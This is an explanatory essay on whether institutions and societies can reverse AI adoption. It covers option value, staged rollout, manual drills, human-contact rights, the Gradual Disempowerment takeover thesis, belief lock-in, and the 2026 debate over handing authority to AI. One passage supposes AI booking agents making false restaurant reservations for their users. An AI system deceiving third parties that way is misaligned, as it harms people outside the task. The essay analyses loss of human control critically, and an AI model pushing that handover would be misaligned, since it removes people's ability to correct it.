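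Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its plan to replace staff with a voice bot before most of the damage was done. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying the new bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union took the matter to the national workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly considered all its needs, and let the 45 employees choose whether to stay.

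The bank could reverse the decision easily because only a few weeks had passed and the workers still knew the job. It also faced a union that could see the call queues and a tribunal that could question the bank's figures. Neither the union nor the tribunal challenged the voice bot itself, and the bank kept it.

### Switching sides of the road

In each of these cases one institution could act alone, but a driver who wants everyone to use the other side of the road cannot switch first without crashing. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, while all their neighbours on the mainland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Even so, 83 percent of voters rejected a change in a 1955 referendum.

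Parliament approved the switch anyway in 1963. Sweden has driven on the right since early on Sunday 3 September 1967, when all traffic stopped, moved to the other side of the road and set off again at five o'clock. The authorities had spent four years changing signs, junctions and buses and teaching the public, at a cost of roughly 600 million kronor. Accidents fell at first, probably because everyone drove carefully, and returned to their earlier level within about two years.

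In Arthur's model, technologies compete for one adopter after another, but a country cannot change which side of the road it drives on one driver at a time. Sweden's switch to the right needed an authority that could set a date for everyone. It was also a much safer choice than most reforms, because neighbouring countries had already shown that driving on the right worked. A funder could similarly have all its advice bureaus return to human advisers on the same day, so that none fell behind the others. But nobody has yet shown that the rebuilt bureau works as well as the example assumes, so it would be wise to test the return in a few places first.

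### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 two papers explained why an irreversible decision needs a larger expected benefit than a reversible one. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that a developer could build on now or later, while Claude Henry studied investment decisions in general. If better information is coming, a choice that leaves both possibilities open has extra value because the decision-maker can use that information. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value in Arrow and Fisher's version.

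Suppose the bureau has adopted the chatbot and no longer needs all its advisers. Keeping them now means giving up the equivalent of 2 resolved cases a week. With probability 0.2, a rebuilt service that resolves 15 more cases a week becomes possible in a later period of the same length, but only if the advisers are still there. The expected gain is 0.2 × 15 = 3 cases a week, more than the 2 given up. The bureau breaks even at a probability of 2/15, or about 13 percent.

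A manager who plans by averages can miss this value. Suppose instead that a rebuild started today would add 15 cases if a pending benefits reform passes and lose 10 if it fails. With a 0.2 chance that it passes, the average is a loss of 5, so she would drop the rebuild and let the advisers go. If she keeps them and waits for the vote, she can rebuild only if the reform passes. The expected gain is again 3 cases, or 1 after subtracting the cost of keeping the advisers.

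The result depends on several assumptions:

- A case resolved later counts as much as one resolved now.
- The 15 is what remains after paying for the rebuild. If the bureau had to bear the original rebuilding cost of 10 a week itself, the gain would be only 5 and the break-even probability would rise to 40 percent.
- The bureau pays for the advisers during one period only. If the chance comes after three periods, it has paid 6 in all, and the probability must exceed 40 percent.
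- The advisers stay, keep their skills, and could not be replaced in time.
- The manager recognises the chance when it comes and takes it.

The probability is the hardest number to estimate. A bureau that has asked for the money five years in a row and got nothing could use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record. Its chance next year would then be one in seven, or 14 percent, barely above the break-even point. But if the same advisers can also take over when the chatbot fails, they are worth 2.25 cases a week or more in the crisis-weeks example, which would cover the cost of keeping them even if the rebuild never happened.

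Option value can also favour adoption. A bureau may learn much more from using the chatbot for six months than from watching what others do in that time. If it can end the contract and still has its advisers, it can try the chatbot and later choose either one.

### Adopting in stages

If a funder gives the chatbot to ten of its twenty bureaus at random and lets the other ten wait, a difference of two cases a week would show in about a month, provided the bureaus were otherwise alike. A single bureau would need ten months with the chatbot and ten without it to detect the same difference. The waiting bureaus also keep their advisers, who could teach the other bureaus if the chatbot works less well than hoped.

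Governments have introduced large programmes in stages. When Mexico began paying poor rural families to send their children to school and to clinics in the late 1990s, it chose 320 of 506 communities at random to start first, with the rest to follow. Enrolment rose more in the communities that started first, and the next government kept the programme and extended it to the cities. The evidence made it easier to continue, and a bad result would have stopped the expansion before everyone depended on the payments.

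If the chatbot does add ten resolved cases a week at each bureau, making ten bureaus wait a year means 5,200 fewer resolved cases. The delay loses far fewer cases if the supplier could not have served all twenty bureaus at once. Some losses, such as a shortage of trained juniors, take longer than a year to appear. The two groups can also affect each other. If advisers who lose their jobs at the first ten bureaus move to the others, the waiting bureaus improve and the chatbot looks worse than it is.

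### Practising without the tool

Bainbridge recommended regular practice by hand to remedy fading skills, and other industries have adopted versions of this. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allow. Netflix wrote a program that randomly shuts down some of its servers during working hours, so its engineers have to build a service that survives such failures.

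If the bureau went without the chatbot for one week a year, it would resolve ten fewer cases, or about 0.2 a week on average. The drill would mainly show whether the advisers can still resolve 55 cases in a crisis, which the bureau has so far only assumed. More frequent drills would mean fewer resolved cases but would also give the advisers real practice. An unannounced drill is a better test, because advisers who know the date may print the latest rules the day before. The manager can limit the harm by switching the chatbot back on if a client is about to lose her home.

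Because disasters are rare, it is hard to prove that drills prevent them. The studies of pilots suggest that practice preserves skill, but they do not show how much practice is enough. A drill must also include the difficult part of the work. The Navy's three hours of lessons preserve knowledge better than they preserve a navigator's speed and judgement.

### Money for staff and a way out of the contract

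A drill is useless if nobody is left to take part. If a manager promises to keep her advisers, a funder can make that promise more credible by paying for a minimum number of them through a separate grant that the bureau may not spend on anything else. American nuclear regulators are stricter and require a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift, however well the automatic controls work.

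Minimum staffing can pay for itself. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) studied hospitals in Queensland, Australia, after the state limited the number of patients per nurse. Compared with other hospitals, fewer patients died or were readmitted, and the savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. But those nurses treated patients every day, while advisers kept mainly as backup for a chatbot would produce much less, so their cost would be harder to recover.

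Whether an institution can go back also depends on its contract with the supplier. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, customers of cloud services can generally leave with two months' notice and take their data with them. From January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge them for switching. Such rights can also help customers who stay. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T lowered its prices for toll-free services after American companies gained the right in 1993 to take their numbers to a rival.

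A short notice period may make the chatbot more expensive, because the supplier has less time to recover the cost of setting it up. Data portability helps an institution switch to another chatbot more than it helps it return to human advisers, because an adviser's experience can't be exported like data.

### The right to reach a person

Some laws now guarantee contact with a human being:

- *Spain:* A customer service law passed in December 2025 entitles customers of large companies and essential services to speak to a person if they ask. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. The law also requires them to answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes on average.
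- *European Union:* The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made entirely by machine if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. A newer directive, in application since June 2026, lets people who buy financial services online ask for a person when the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool.
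- *United States:* The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would require companies to say when a caller is talking to AI and to transfer her to a person in the United States on request. There is no general federal right of this kind.

A company that competes for customers may offer human contact without a law requiring it, as Klarna did. People who depend on a benefits office can't switch to a competitor, as Robodebt showed, so a legal right would help them more. But the Spanish law and the American bill mainly cover commercial services.

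The right to speak to a person helps only if that person can resolve the problem. In Michigan, human involvement did not prevent thousands of false accusations. A badly written law would allow an employee to simply read the chatbot's answer aloud. The agent therefore needs access to the file, enough time, and the power to change a decision. Demand for staff will be highest when the tool fails. If 100 clients ask for an adviser in the same week and the bureau has kept enough staff for 20, the other 80 will have to wait.

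### When a required fallback does harm

Grocers and banks in Sweden object to paying to handle cash, which few customers use. Finance Sweden, the bankers' association, adds that legal duties to accept cash would increase money laundering, and wants the state to take more responsibility. New Jersey bans self-service petrol stations, so drivers pay for an attendant even if they would rather fill the tank themselves. A rule meant to keep a return to the old way possible can likewise preserve jobs that customers no longer need and make everyone pay for them. If the old service was bad, the rule also protects the people who ran it.

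The bureau's numbers support part of this objection. Suppose a funder requires all twenty of its bureaus to keep their advisers, and each bureau loses 2 cases a week as a result. Five of them each have a 40 percent chance of a rebuild that adds 15 cases a week, and the other fifteen each have a 5 percent chance. The rule loses 40 cases a week for an expected gain of 41.25, so it barely comes out ahead. If the funder could identify the five promising bureaus and support only those, it would give up 10 cases a week and expect to gain 30. A regulator rarely has that much information, but a uniform rule is plainly wasteful where return is unlikely or would bring little benefit.

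The funder could instead require a result, such as help within a day when the chatbot fails, and let each bureau decide how to provide it. Neighbouring bureaus might share a team of advisers, as long as they did not all depend on the same chatbot. The Swedish cash machines show why the funder would have to test such arrangements, not just count them. It could also give the rule an end date, so that somebody has to show every few years that the fallback is still worth its cost. Like a limit on the accuracy of AI advice, a required fallback makes ordinary weeks worse in return for a benefit that may come later. The people who are worse off in those weeks should be able to see how large the benefit is expected to be.

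## Whether the argument holds for a whole society

An advice bureau that has made a mistake can copy a neighbouring bureau, hire an adviser trained elsewhere or ask its funder for help. Countries can also learn from each other, as Sweden did when it switched to driving on the right. But if every country hands the same work to AI, perhaps because each fears falling behind, no country will still have the old arrangement for others to copy, and no larger body can pay to rebuild it.

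### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if AI never improves suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without people's labour and consent.
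3. AI that can do most of this work removes the need for people, so their strikes and purchases count for less.
4. Each replacement makes sense for the company or government that makes it, and those that hold back lose ground to rivals.
5. People who lose influence in one area find it harder to defend their influence in others.
6. In the end, people may be unable to change course, or even to secure what they need to live.

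A government might serve people because it needs the taxes from their work. Suppose it raises 90 of every 100 dollars from people's work and 10 from the profits of AI. Closing half its schools would save 5 dollars but eventually lower people's earnings by a fifth, which would cost 18 dollars in tax. Even a government that cared only about money would keep the schools open. If only 10 of the 100 dollars came from people's work, the closures would still save 5 dollars but would cost only 2 in tax.

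Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens. The evidence on oil is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over income that had previously gone to foreign companies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need but who vote. Pensions are an easy case, though, because most workers expect to retire one day.

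The third premise is a forecast about AI. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both. Workers in the United States have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, through several waves of automation. If a few essential jobs still need people, those workers can strike, though this may not help anyone else.

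Given the fifth premise, an obvious remedy might fail. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Culture may change in a similar way. Customs that badly harmed a community used to die out with it, but AI could keep spreading an idea without people's help. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and mostly harmless example of "Sydney", a moody character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about Sydney online, their posts became training data for later models, and people could then easily get other companies' models to behave like it.

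People might grow richer throughout this process. They would then be no worse off than before, but worse off than they could have been, because they could no longer direct the economy towards what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these to more profitable use.

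### Would loyal AI representatives protect people?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that the argument holds if everyone can have an AI that faithfully serves them. The AI could invest their savings, read every contract and warn them when a new law would reduce their influence. If everyone's AI invests equally well, people keep roughly the share of wealth they started with, even if they no longer work. This does little for people who start with nothing, but they would still have a vote and good advice on how to use it.

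Much depends on whether staying in control reduces a group's wealth once or slows its growth every year. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One lets AI decide everything, and its wealth grows by 10 percent a year. The other understands and approves what its AI does, and its wealth grows by 9 percent. The careful group's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 percent to 39 percent after 50 years and 29 percent after 100. If the careful group instead loses a tenth of its wealth at the start and then grows as fast as the other, its share stays at 47 percent. Critics of the paper expect something like the one-off loss, while its defenders expect a lasting disadvantage. Even 29 percent of a much larger total is a lot of wealth, so slower growth is most dangerous where a small lead can decide the outcome, as it might in a war.

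Loyal representatives could also harm each other's owners. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when AI booking systems reserve tables under false pretences so that their users can choose later. The restaurants' systems overbook in response, and hundreds of people can't get a table while fully booked restaurants stand half empty, even though each system has done what its owner wanted. The representatives might be clever enough to agree on a rule against false bookings, but a researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* is unsure whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. In an arms race, for example, the weaker side might reject even a well-designed treaty for fear of losing its power later.

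The critics add that a company's owners would ask their AI whether a change would leave them powerless, and would reject the change if the answer was yes. Defenders of the paper reply that a company whose managers stop to discuss such advice will lose to one that lets AI act immediately. People also ignore good advice, as the Kenyan clinicians often did when AI warned them about their patients.

Other critics think power is more likely to end up with a few people than with AI. They expect that developers will be able to prevent their AI systems from lying in serious ways, that the law will not let AI own property for itself, and that there will be no world war. If so, AI will still have human owners who can change what it does. But a ruler with loyal AI would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A co-author conceded that the paper could have covered such power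 grabs, but added that when change is slow, they are hard to distinguish from growing fast enough to keep up with rivals.

The critics' version needs fewer assumptions because the owners can keep control of the AI that serves them. Ordinary citizens would lose influence in both versions, but the remedies differ. Rules that limit how much AI one person can control would do little if competition were taking influence away from everyone.

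### Hartzog and Silbey on courts, universities and the press

Hartzog and Silbey make a related argument about existing AI. They blame its "affordances", the features of an object that encourage certain uses. They say these features encourage people to hand over skilled work, to make decisions without stopping to think or object, and to ask a machine instead of a colleague, which leaves them more isolated.

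These institutions matter to a whole society because they find and correct mistakes made elsewhere. Newspapers exposed Robodebt's false debts, and a court case ended the income averaging behind them. If journalists and judges relied on the same kind of software as the benefits office, they might miss the same errors.

Hartzog and Silbey accept that civic institutions were already fragile and ineffective, and that removing AI would not necessarily repair them. They also discuss a more hopeful proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, in which a public body would use AI only if particular people remain accountable, staff can check that the system works, and the system does not undermine the body's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such rules rarely survive where people have strong reasons to save money or finish quickly.

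Robodebt supports that reply, but AT&T and the banks introduced their machines more carefully, so incentives do not always defeat good design. Those machines were much simpler than modern AI, but Hartzog and Silbey go much further and claim that AI will damage institutions even when people use it in the best possible way. Their essay gives reasons to expect this damage but does not measure it. In the Chinese hospital trial, patients who first talked to a chatbot found it easier to communicate with their specialist, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI always isolates people.

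Perlman compares the tool with no help, which makes sense for a person who cannot afford a lawyer. The comparison is less useful for judging the tool's effect on the courts as a whole, because thousands of people could each get better help while fewer lawyers learned to argue a case.

### When models learn from the people they advise

A society might also lose its ability to notice a mistake. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Qiu and colleagues, concerns a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from their writing and repeat them to users, whose writing then trains later models. It hypothesizes that this loop will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs. Lock-in here means that a set of ideas has become dominant and persistent, not that leaving a tool has become expensive.

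Suppose people's evidence makes a false claim look twice as likely to be true as false, so they are 67 percent confident in it. A model trained on their writing gives the same odds of 2 to 1. If they mistake its answer for independent evidence, they multiply the two sets of odds and get 4 to 1, or 80 percent confidence. If they then make the same mistake with a new model trained on their updated writing, the odds rise to 16 to 1. A third round raises them to 256 to 1, or over 99 percent confidence.

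When a model repeats people's own claim back to them, they can become more confident in it even though nobody has discovered anything new. If strong evidence then appears, with odds of 10 to 1 against the claim, people who had avoided this loop would fall to 17 percent confidence, while those who had been through it would still be 96 percent sure. People can avoid the problem entirely if they realise that the model is only repeating what they told it.

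Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a mathematical model, simulations using language models, and records of real conversations with GPT models. In the real conversations, the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. They call this the first real-world evidence of a feedback loop that reinforces users' beliefs.

The drop fits the hypothesis but has other possible explanations. A new version may attract different users, or the same users may bring it different tasks. People can also discuss a narrower range of ideas without believing anything false. The paper leaves open how much AI's usefulness for exploring new ideas offsets the loop. In the experiments that Tappin describes, exploring public issues with ChatGPT made people's beliefs more accurate. A single conversation can't show what happens over many rounds of training. However,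 developers can also train models on sources other than their users, such as experiments and checked proofs.

### Company leaders argue over handing decisions to AI

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He called this a "silent consensus" and urged people to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people held this view because they thought such a future was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who held the view Ball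 described. The employee did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity, but saw no other way forward and preferred it to everyone dying.

On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Their argument resembles the one for self-driving cars, in that refusing to let AI decide becomes irrational or even wrong once it is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "life-critical" decisions should go to AI, although he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

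Rivals publicly took the opposite position. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Elon Musk was more resigned and repeated his old prediction that people will be like pet Labradors to superintelligent AI.

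Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei, too, called letting AI govern "a terrible idea". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that more freedom for AI in such tasks would in many cases "save a lot of lives". But he would accept limits on AI that builds more powerful AI, and a slower rollout where many people might lose their jobs. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him on that point.

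Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times article *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements support the original report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but argues that no company has a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligent AI. The reported consensus rests on anonymous sources, and these executives all lead competing companies, so neither the accusations nor the denials are strong evidence of what the companies will do.

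Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is reasonable, but it does not rebut Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument does not depend on anyone handing over a government. Australia's ministers remained in office throughout Robodebt while software decided who owed money. A better test may be whether people can take a task back from software. An airline can require its pilots to fly by hand, but a ministry that has dismissed everyone who understood its benefit rules would need years before it could work without its software.

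### Recovery after earlier technologies

Industrial Britain is a good reason for optimism. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent from 1780 to 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent. During the nineteenth century, Parliament also limited factory hours, legalised trade unions, gave many working men the vote and set up public schools. It would have been wrong to conclude in 1840 that machines had trapped the country, although many people lived and died before wages caught up.

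Kulveit and colleagues would answer that factories still needed workers, so workers could strike. This probably explains much of the recovery, but not all of it. In 1842 Parliament barred women, girls and young boys from working underground in mines. These workers had no vote and little power to strike, but other people had taken up their cause. A society whose members no longer had economic power would have to rely much more on such sympathy, and on votes.

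AI may also make it easier to organise. Suppose a bad housing rule costs each of 1,000 tenants £100, and changing it would take £150 worth of each tenant's time in meetings and letters. The tenants are better off putting up with the rule. If AI assistants reduced the time needed to £20 worth, each tenant would gain £80 by helping to change the rule. A tenant could still do better by letting the others do the work, and the landlords would have AI assistants too. Even so, making it easier to organise should help large groups most, because small groups already find it easy.

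Kulveit and colleagues recommend some tools of this kind, such as AI delegates that argue for people's interests and better ways to forecast and bargain. They would also tax AI's revenues and require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect the temptation to evade such rules to grow with the profits at stake. Timing is another difficulty. Britain had most of a century to adapt, but Trivedi and colleagues point out that a developer can change an AI system within days, while laws and skills take months or years to change.

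### What would count as evidence of a trap

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much national income goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how well elections still influence what governments do. Most of these figures would measure how much a society depends on AI. Dependence alone does not show that a society is trapped, since modern societies also depend on electricity and few people would call that a trap.

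Failed attempts to leave would be better evidence. Suppose a parliament votes to return benefit decisions to human officials and provides the money, and the public continues to support the change. If the country still can't make the change after several years because nobody knows how to do the work any more, it is stuck with the automated system. If this happened in many services and many countries at once, it would be strong evidence of a society-wide trap. A country that returned to human officials without lasting harm would be evidence against such a trap, and other countries could copy it.

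Researchers could also look for earlier signs by comparing countries. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that come to rely less on taxes from work should begin to neglect schools and health care more than governments where this shift is slower. They should also become less likely to adopt policies that most voters support. Small changes would be hard to detect. If the share of popular proposals that became law fell from 40 to 30 percent, researchers would need about 350 proposals from each period to have a good chance of distinguishing the decline from chance.

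Such a decline could also have causes other than AI, such as a change in who pays for election campaigns. Comparing countries helps rule these out, but only while some countries adopt AI more slowly or differently.
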